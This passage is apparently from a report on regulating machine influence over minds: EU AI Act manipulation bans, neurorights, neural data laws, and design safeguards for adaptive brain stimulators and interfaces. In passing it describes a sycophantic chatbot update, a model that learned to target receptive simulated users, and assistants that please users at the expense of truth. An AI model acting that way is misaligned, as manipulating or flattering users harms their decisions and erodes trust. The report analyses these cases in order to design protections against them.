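The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal limit on machine influence. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains what has to be true before the ban takes effect:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
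- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
- A plausible causal link connects the technique, the decision and the harm.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, which matters for systems that learn to influence their users without being told to. A company may escape the ban if the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards before releasing it. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. They also mention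 brain-computer interfaces as a technology that could make subliminal manipulation more sophisticated.

The threshold for harm is high. If a company used an assistant with a hidden goal to sell people an overpriced fitness tracker, this would probably qualify as a prohibited technique. But each buyer's loss might not count as significant, although the guidelines allow regulators to consider scale and cumulative effects. The guidelines also extend the ban to influence on opinions and values, and the algorithm on X shifted some political opinions. But a regulator would still have to show both a prohibited technique and a significant harm, and a small average shift in survey answers is not enough to show either.

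OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 came after the ban had begun to apply. It would also be a hard case, because OpenAI released no evidence about what users went on to do. The requirement that people would otherwise have decided differently is a version of the test that experimenters use, and a company's ordinary logs can't show whether it is met. An effective regulator would therefore need the power to order experiments, or at least to see the results of the company's own experiments.

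A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The model that learned to pick out a receptive 2 percent of simulated users would fall under it only if those users were receptive for one of these reasons. Otherwise a regulator would have to rely on the general ban.

Ruth's implant would almost certainly be lawful under both. The Act's preamble protects legitimate medical treatment that patients have agreed to. The Commission's guidelines also confirm that laboratory research on manipulative techniques may continue, though tests in real-world conditions don't get the same exemption. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this ban applies only where the EU's data protection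 law doesn't.

### Neurorights

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind from technology. Chile adopted the idea in a 2021 constitutional amendment, which requires technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity and requires legislation to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. The amendment's wording covers influence on the mind as well as brain data, but the Emotiv case, its best-known use, concerned only data.

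UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes it as the first global standard for neural data. It also advises against non-medical use by children and calls for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The recommendation doesn't bind governments, so Ruth couldn't sue anyone under it.

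In the United States, Vermont came close to a detailed law on influence. The governor approved the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026) on 18 May. The act recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". It also recognises a right to change one's decision about neurotechnology, which directly addresses the worry about sealed choices. But it defines none of these terms, gives companies no specific duties and sets no penalties. A state council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027.

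An earlier version of the bill was much more specific. It defined "consciousness bypass" as using electrical or optical stimulation to manipulate someone's brain activity without their awareness. A manufacturer would have needed written consent for every category of action in which its brain-computer interface bypassed the user's conscious decisions. Consent obtained through such a bypass wouldn't have counted, and each violation could have cost up to $10,000.

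Even this version might not have covered Ruth. It defined a brain-computer interface as a device that lets its user "interact with a computer by means of brain activity only", which poorly describes an implant that adjusts its own current. It would also have left out sounds and pictures, the only means by which consumer headbands and feeds can affect people. A better definition would start from the effect on the person and whether they agreed to it, however the machine produces that effect.

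### Laws about neural data

Most American laws on the subject govern what companies do with brain recordings. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* compares the four states that had passed such laws by early 2026, and their rules differ considerably.

Colorado requires consent before a company collects neural data, but its definition covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify people. A headband maker that already knows its customer's name could argue that it uses the recordings to adjust a sound, not to identify anyone. Connecticut also requires consent, but covers only data from the central nervous system, which leaves out signals from the nerves in the arm. California lets people opt out of some uses instead of asking them to opt in.

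Montana's law comes closest to regulating influence, because it requires companies to get separate consent before using people's neural data to market products to them. But according to Mondaq, the law applies only to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data, so it may exclude many makers of brain-sensing headbands.

Vermont's general privacy law will treat neural data as sensitive from January 2028, according to Mondaq's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law*. From January 2027, California will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. The California law has an exception for safety and a maximum penalty of $500 per violation, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026).

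Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that, at the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act case by case against unfair or deceptive practices, including the misuse of neural data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Ruth's implant would therefore fall mainly under the FDA, which judges whether treatments are safe and effective, and a wellness headband mainly under the FTC.

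| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Influence on the mind, or data? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies | Influence, if significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Applies | Influence through the design of online platforms |
| Chile's constitution | Applies | Both, though the best-known case was about data |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Adopted, not binding | Both |
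| Vermont's Act 101 | In force, without duties or penalties | Both |
| Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana | In force | Data |
| California's workplace law | From January 2027 | Data, and guesses about emotion |
| Vermont's privacy law | From January 2028 | Data |

Data laws still give some protection against steering, because a closed-loop system has to record a person's brain activity to adjust its next action. A person who refuses the recording also prevents that adjustment. But consent usually covers the whole product. Under most of these laws, someone who agrees to be recorded because they want to sleep better has no further say in how the company tries to influence their brain rhythms.

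The law professor Nita Farahany, who co-wrote the fiduciary proposal, told CalMatters that a Californian bill against selling neural data wouldn't stop a large company such as Meta from keeping the data for its own personalised advertising.

In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) identify another omission. They argue that neither the EU's data protection law nor the AI Act deals properly with a language model's interpretation of brain signals. A model might turn a signal associated with frustration into a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a complaint of pain. The company could store the signal lawfully and securely while the model misstated what a paralysed person meant. Somebody has to be responsible if a listener acts on the model's sentence, and the speaker may have no way to object except through the model.

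Neural data laws also don't cover machines that steer people without reading their brains. California's definition expressly excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as clicks and pauses. The controller that hid rewards behind a square used only people's choices, and the political chatbots used only their words. These experiments produced some of the clearest effects on decisions and beliefs so far. If a company had run them on its customers, a law that protects only brain recordings would not have applied.

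## Design rules that keep the influence visible and reversible

Ruth's clinician could have refused the update to her stimulator if the software had needed a clinician's approval to change the threshold. Engineers and researchers have proposed several such design rules, many of which appear in the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices such as insulin pumps and ventilators that adjust treatment based on readings from the body. Manufacturers don't have to follow it, and the FDA notes that implanted brain stimulators may need further rules, partly because patients use them for so long. Some of these rules could also apply to feeds and chat assistants, but others don't suit them.

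### Who may change the target

A machine that can revise its own target may work toward something nobody chose. The simplest protection is to let the control software read the target but not change it. Only a named person, such as the patient or the clinician, can change the target, and the device records who changed it and when. This would also make it easier to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

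The FDA doesn't go this far. It asks manufacturers to explain whether a device sets its own target level for a reading and which settings users can change.

The rule has to lock the marker and the threshold as well as the target, because a machine with a locked target could still drift by changing how it measures success. The update to Ruth's stimulator changed her treatment by changing only the threshold.

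The lock creates work for patients and clinicians. In Berlin, Busch and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for eight people with Parkinson's disease. In 3 of the 16 brain hemispheres, the beta rhythm rose or fell over several days, so thresholds that had worked no longer suited the patient. Patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits, and one gave up because the visits seemed too burdensome for the benefit. As a compromise, the device might propose a new threshold, which a clinician could accept or refuse remotely.

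Since the person's own wishes may drift too, the device should also keep the original target on record.

### Limits on size and speed

Limits reduce the damage when a machine misreads the person. When one of the Berlin patients walked, the movement created electrical artefacts that the device detected as a stronger beta rhythm, so it raised the current. Involuntary movements can cause the same error. Too much current can make those movements worse, which can create more artefacts and raise the current further.

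Busch and colleagues lowered this patient's upper limit, took readings only from the hemisphere with fewer artefacts, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding. Among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation at the same contacts, the current had been constant, averaging 2.04 milliamperes, and could now vary on average between 1.71 and 2.28. Even a badly wrong reading could therefore raise the current only about 12 percent above its old level.

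The FDA suggests limits on the amount delivered at any moment, the total over time and the speed of change. The total should include treatment that the body hasn't responded to yet. Otherwise, a device that detects no effect may give a second dose before the first has worked.

A device can also get stuck at a limit, where it works like an ordinary constant stimulator. This had happened in 6 of the 16 hemispheres by the first follow-up visit because the thresholds didn't fit. FDA recommends warning the user when a device stays at its maximum for longer than expected. It also notes that a device can hide a patient's decline by holding a reading steady, because the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds.

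Unlike electric current, the persuasive force of a sentence has no natural unit. A feed could limit hours of use or the share of posts on one topic, but a company could evade either limit by showing more persuasive posts. In simulations, researchers have tried capping or penalizing preference shifts. These methods target the effect itself, but how well they work depends on how accurately that effect is estimated.

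### An override that works in every state

*Help, hope, and hype* (Clausen and colleagues, 2017) proposed that every semi-autonomous brain-controlled device have a "veto control", or emergency stop. According to the Wyss Center's *Who is responsible if a brain controlled robot drops a baby*, someone who picked up a baby with a robot that had no reliable override might be negligent, even if using the robot for safer tasks was reasonable.

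An override needs a different signal from the commands it cancels. In the kitchen experiment in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, the software correctly identified which of two movements people were imagining only 59 percent of the time. A cancel command that used the same brain signals would have failed about as often. The designers used a jaw clench instead, which the software detected with 96 percent accuracy. But when someone clenched to reject an action, the robot carried out the only alternative on the screen, so people could switch between the two actions but couldn't reject both. Some people with severe paralysis couldn't use this override at all, because they can't clench their jaws.

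A separate channel for stopping the device doesn't help if the device removes the patient's wish to use it. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients. After a change of settings, seven of them had phases of hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy that is milder than mania, lasting about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, so they would have had little reason to press a stop button.

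In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, two of ten patients became hypomanic while doctors were adjusting their stimulators. Both were staying in the clinic, so staff noticed and reduced or stopped the stimulation within hours, which ended the symptoms at once. If the patients had been at home, the hypomania might have lasted much longer. Hypomania also occurs in the treatment of Parkinson's disease. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that about 4 percent of people who receive stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus become hypomanic.

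An override for every state therefore can't rely only on the person in that state. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* discusses letting patients reject an upcoming change in stimulation and name a caregiver who can help adjust the device. The patient would make both choices before the new setting could affect their judgement. But the caregiver could also turn off happiness that the patient has a right to. Some researchers in that study worried that they could undermine patients' autonomy by stepping in. A setting that expires unless the patient renews it during a pause would give the caregiver less power.

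The emergency stop also has to be safe, and switching everything off may not be. FDA recommends a fallback mode for faults. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device can continue at a fixed level and show the user why it switched. The mode should not interfere with a user who wants to take over. For many stimulators, the best emergency setting is probably a constant current that the patient has already tolerated.

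### Logs that separate the contributions

When a person and a machine move a cursor together, its path doesn't show how much each contributed. A log can record the person's decoded command, the machine's command, the machine's share (α) and the final movement at each moment. An investigator can then calculate where the person's command alone would have sent the cursor next. The FDA recommends that medical devices log their settings, changes of mode, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. Such a log would have shown when Ruth's threshold changed and how many bursts she received before the loan.

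This method is better at separating the person's commands from the machine's than at showing how the machine influenced the person. Suppose α is 0.2, so the log attributes 80 percent of every movement to the person. If the machine pushes the cursor toward the left-hand target early on and the person decides to go along with it, the later commands are the person's own, but the person might never have given them without the push. On a feed, the log would attribute every click to the user. To detect such influence, an auditor could look for a shift in the pattern of choices, as George and colleagues propose, or change the machine's target and see whether the person's choices follow.

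The "person's command" in the log is the decoder's estimate of what the person wanted. If the decoder is wrong, the log will record its mistake as the person's intention. To be useful as evidence, the log should also include the decoder's confidence in each estimate. This extra data reveals more about the person's brain, so the log needs stricter protection.

### Warning the user in real time

*Symbolic feedback for transparent fault anticipation in neuroergonomic brain-machine interfaces* (Mahrouk, 2025) describes software that shows the user a warning symbol, such as a triangle for "system diverging", when incoming signals stop matching the intention it had inferred. In simulations, the warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds before an error, compared with 0.6 seconds for conventional neural networks.

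The same paper gives average lead times of only 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for the individual warning symbols, which is hard to reconcile with 2.3 seconds. One second might be enough time to clench the jaw, but it is hardly enough to work out what an unfamiliar symbol means.

The users were simulated too. Mahrouk also ran the software on public recordings of real brain activity, but the people recorded never saw the symbols. The reported gains in trust and understanding therefore reflect the simulation's assumptions about people, and only a test with real users can show whether the symbols help.

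False alarms could be a serious problem. The symbol that warns of conflicting intentions had a false positive rate of 13 percent. Patient 3's experience with her seizure warning device suggests that a display that never stops can be unbearable even if it accurately conveys uncertainty.

### When quick success hides a lasting loss

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) proposes that an interface should adapt its help to the situation instead of leaving the user to interpret every warning. Her proposal starts from a failure she calls "neuroadaptive overfitting". A machine-learning model overfits when it matches the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. Similarly, an interface can adapt to quick signs of success, such as how readily the user accepts its suggestions, and drift away from what the user wants in the long run. She compares this to chat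 assistants that learn to please people at the expense of the truth.

She expresses the failure as a pair of changes that occur as the assistance adapts:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P is a short-term measure and G is a lasting goal specified in advance. Suppose a stroke patient practises with a robotic glove. P is the number of grasps out of 100 that the patient completes with the glove, and G is the number completed without it. As the glove adapts to give more help, P rises from 70 to 90, but G falls from 50 to 40.

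The definition excludes some similar problems. If the glove had helped too much from the first day and never adapted, Nagarajan would call it over-assistance. If the patient relied on the glove too heavily for reasons unrelated to its design, the problem would be the patient's response. Errors in reading the brain signals don't count either. The distinctions matter because each problem needs a different fix. It also matters to specify G in advance, because anyone who checks enough measures afterwards will find one that has fallen.

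Her remedy is a gate that selects one of three modes at each moment:

mode = π(E, U, S, F, G)

E is the evidence from the decoder, U is uncertainty, S is the stakes, F is the user's fatigue or effort, and G is the goals the user or clinician has set. The function π turns these into a decision. In fast mode, the system completes words or smooths a movement by itself. In guarded mode, it might show several ranked alternatives or ask for a light confirmation. In slow mode, it asks for explicit confirmation, takes no action, calls in a clinician or returns control to the user.

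### A coffee order and a medical decision

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A woman who can't speak uses an interface that decodes part of a sentence and completes the rest. The gate might treat her sentences like this:

| | 95% confident | 60% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee order | Fast: speaks the sentence | Guarded: shows three alternatives |
| Medical decision | Slow: asks her to confirm the exact sentence | Slow: offers no completion and lets her spell it out |

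Nagarajan gives no formula for the boundaries, but a simple calculation produces similar ones. Suppose a confirmation takes 3 seconds and a wrong coffee order takes 20 seconds to correct. At 95 percent confidence, speaking without asking loses an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 second, so the system should speak without asking. At 60 percent, it loses an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 seconds, so the system should ask first. The two options take the same time on average at 85 percent. If a misunderstanding about treatment takes an hour to undo, that threshold rises above 99.9 percent, and the system should practically always ask.

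This assumes the confidence figure is accurate. If the system reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time, speaking without asking adds 4 seconds per coffee order, so it should ask first.

A more serious problem is that the confidence can come from the language model rather than the woman's brain activity. Suppose her brain activity alone makes "stop the treatment" twice as likely as "continue the treatment", but a language model, based on what people usually say, rates "continue" 38 times as likely as "stop". Combining the two gives odds of 38 to 2, or 95 percent confidence in "continue", even though her brain activity favored "stop". A gate that used only the final percentage would miss this conflict. Nagarajan's gate takes the decoder's evidence as a separate input, so it could in principle detect it.

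Two other inputs, stakes and fatigue, are harder to use. The system has to judge the stakes from a sentence it may have misread, and even an order for decaf could matter a great deal to someone with a heart condition. Nagarajan lists fatigue among the signs that should make a system more cautious, but she also values fast assistance because it reduces fatigue. A tired user may need fewer questions but also be more likely to answer them carelessly.

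### Testing the assistance separately

If a new interface produces better sentences, the improvement may come from better decoding or from more assistance. Nagarajan proposes an experiment that changes only the assistance. Researchers could record a person's attempts to speak and feed the same decoded signals to three versions of the system: the decoder alone, the decoder with sentence completion, and the decoder with completion that takes account of uncertainty. Any difference between the results would come from the assistance.

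She suggests that users then rate whether each sentence feels like their own, and that researchers measure how often and how quickly they correct it. The ratings alone may be unreliable, because people in the cursor experiments often felt in control of movements they hadn't produced. A better check would be to have users choose the intended sentence beforehand, using a slower but more reliable method.

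The experiment can show that completion changes what people seem to mean, but on its own it can't show neuroadaptive overfitting. That failure develops as the system and the user adapt to each other, which can't happen with a recording. Nagarajan therefore also proposes longer studies that compare fixed assistance, assistance that maximises performance and assistance that responds to uncertainty and stakes.

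She presents the framework as a design to test, not a finished algorithm, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. She cites earlier work in which changing a decoder altered how hard users worked but barely affected their performance. An ordinary performance score could therefore plausibly miss a loss, but the earlier work doesn't show that the gate would prevent one.

### Periods without assistance

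When a machine always helps, its user can fail to notice how much they depend on it. The FDA lists "skill degradation" among the hazards of automated devices, because clinicians who stop making a decision may forget how to make it. A scheduled period with less help, or none, would reveal such a loss and let people reconsider the machine's goals while it is influencing them less.

Nagarajan recommends withdrawing assistance under controlled conditions and plotting an "assistance-dose curve", though she has not run such a test. To plot the curve, researchers would give people different amounts of help and measure both the immediate and the lasting results. The useful limit is the point beyond which more help improves only the immediate result.

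Busch and colleagues compared constant and adaptive stimulation, giving patients about two weeks of each. Patients' average rating of their well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 with adaptive stimulation, but they knew which kind they were receiving, and the order wasn't random. One patient rated the adaptive version higher but went back to constant stimulation because the adaptive version hadn't solved a problem with walking. Trying both let this patient consider a problem that the average ratings had missed.

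The right schedule for withdrawing assistance depends on what the assistance is for. A stroke patient who uses an assistive glove wants to move without it eventually, so a test without it measures progress. Someone permanently paralysed doesn't need to prove they can manage without a robotic arm, and a person with severe depression could come to harm during a long pause. For them, a small reduction under supervision may be all that is reasonable.

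Switching a system off also shows only the effects that fade afterward. After researchers switched off X's algorithm, people kept following accounts it had led them to, so an off switch alone doesn't make a feed's influence reversible.

### Outside audit

A company that profits from a system has reasons not to look hard for its harmful effects. An outside auditor could check the other rules by reading the logs, reducing the assistance for a random group and, where safe, changing the target. Nagarajan describes "anti-overfitting audits" that would check whether gains in speed or ease come with losses in agency, effort or long-term benefit. Such an audit could also give a court some evidence about whether a company had met a fiduciary duty of loyalty.

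Auditors first have to know who was supposed to be in charge. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on clinical robots, recommends that manufacturers report the parts of a system's autonomy separately rather than give it a single label. They should state what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and overrides the system. This kind of report would distinguish a stimulator that sets only the timing of its bursts from one that also sets how the patient should feel, even though both might be called "adaptive".

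Comparing systems will be harder. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), researchers have no standard way to evaluate shared control in brain-computer interfaces, which makes results from different studies difficult to compare. An audit also covers only the version the auditor saw, so the company would need a new audit after an update like Ruth's.

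### A game that people played better with fewer choices

These rules mostly protect the person's freedom to choose, but restricting that freedom can also help. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play ten rounds each of a wildfire-fighting game. On each turn, the player put out the fire on one burning tile of a 100-tile map, while the other fires could spread.

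On every turn, an AI agent scored the burning tiles from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The system let the player select only tiles within ε of the top score and faded the others. Suppose four tiles scored 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. With ε at 1, the player could choose any of them. With ε at 0.1, the player could almost always choose only between the first two, and with ε at 0, almost always only the first. The exceptions came from a little randomness that the researchers added.

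At the best setting, around 0.1, people playing with the agent's help lost 29.65 percent fewer tiles to fire than people playing without it, and 2.31 percent fewer than the agent playing alone. The smaller gain is less certain because the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best one, so it may partly reflect luck. Still, the agent was far better at the game than unaided people, and leaving the close decisions to people at least did no harm.

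The system steered players by limiting their choices. This seems acceptable here because the restriction served the players' own goal of a high score, and the top tenth earned double pay. Players could also see which tiles the system had excluded, and the restriction ended with the game.

In the game with two squares, by contrast, the players knew nothing about the target. If someone had fully explained the system to the players in both games, the firefighters would probably have played much the same way, while the people choosing squares would have played differently. Steering that works only while people don't know about it needs a much stronger justification.

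Even the wildfire system would break some of the other rules. Players could not choose a faded tile, even when they spotted a mistake by the agent. In a hospital, a similar system might improve the average result but exclude the right treatment for a patient with a rare condition, so the doctor would need a way to override it. Straitouri and colleagues accept that high-stakes uses would require attention to safety and fairness, and that one toy game may not represent other tasks. Their results cover only scores during assisted play, so they don't show whether people became better or worse at fighting the fire alone.

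Their algorithm looks for the value of ε that produces the best score. A shop could run the same algorithm to find how much choice makes customers spend the most, so whether the system is acceptable depends on who chose the score.

### What the rules ask of people

Every confirmation takes effort. In the coffee example, someone who spoke 100 sentences a day would spend five minutes confirming them all, and a gate that requested confirmation for only 20 would cut this to one minute. Even five minutes could be tiring, because *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes direct control of a brain-computer interface as slow and mentally demanding. People who confirm almost everything may also stop reading what they confirm, which would make the question useless when it mattered.

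In the kitchen experiment, giving a command took people an average of 17 seconds with full automation, 143 seconds with shared control and 250 seconds in the most manual mode. Most preferred full automation for routine tasks, though they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene when necessary. Requiring them to approve every step would have protected a kind of control they didn't want.

*Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result over a longer period. The researchers interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery to implant a stimulator, and interviewed most of them again three and six months afterwards. Patients wanted less control over the settings as time went on, although the researchers had expected them to want more. Among the 39 people with complete interviews, the share who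 gave reasons for wanting no control rose from 54 to 77 percent, while the share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49 to 31 percent. Many gave reasons on both sides.

Over the same months, the patients came to feel more in control of their lives overall. Those who gained more sense of control also tended to lose more interest in the settings, although the relationship was modest. This fits the relational view of agency.

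But these patients had constant stimulators, which they could still switch off. They wanted to leave the settings to clinicians they had met and trusted, and nobody asked them about a device that adjusted itself. Agreeing to let a clinician choose the settings does not mean agreeing to let a software company choose them. The patients' answers support a right to hand over control, provided that people know who is receiving it and can take it back.
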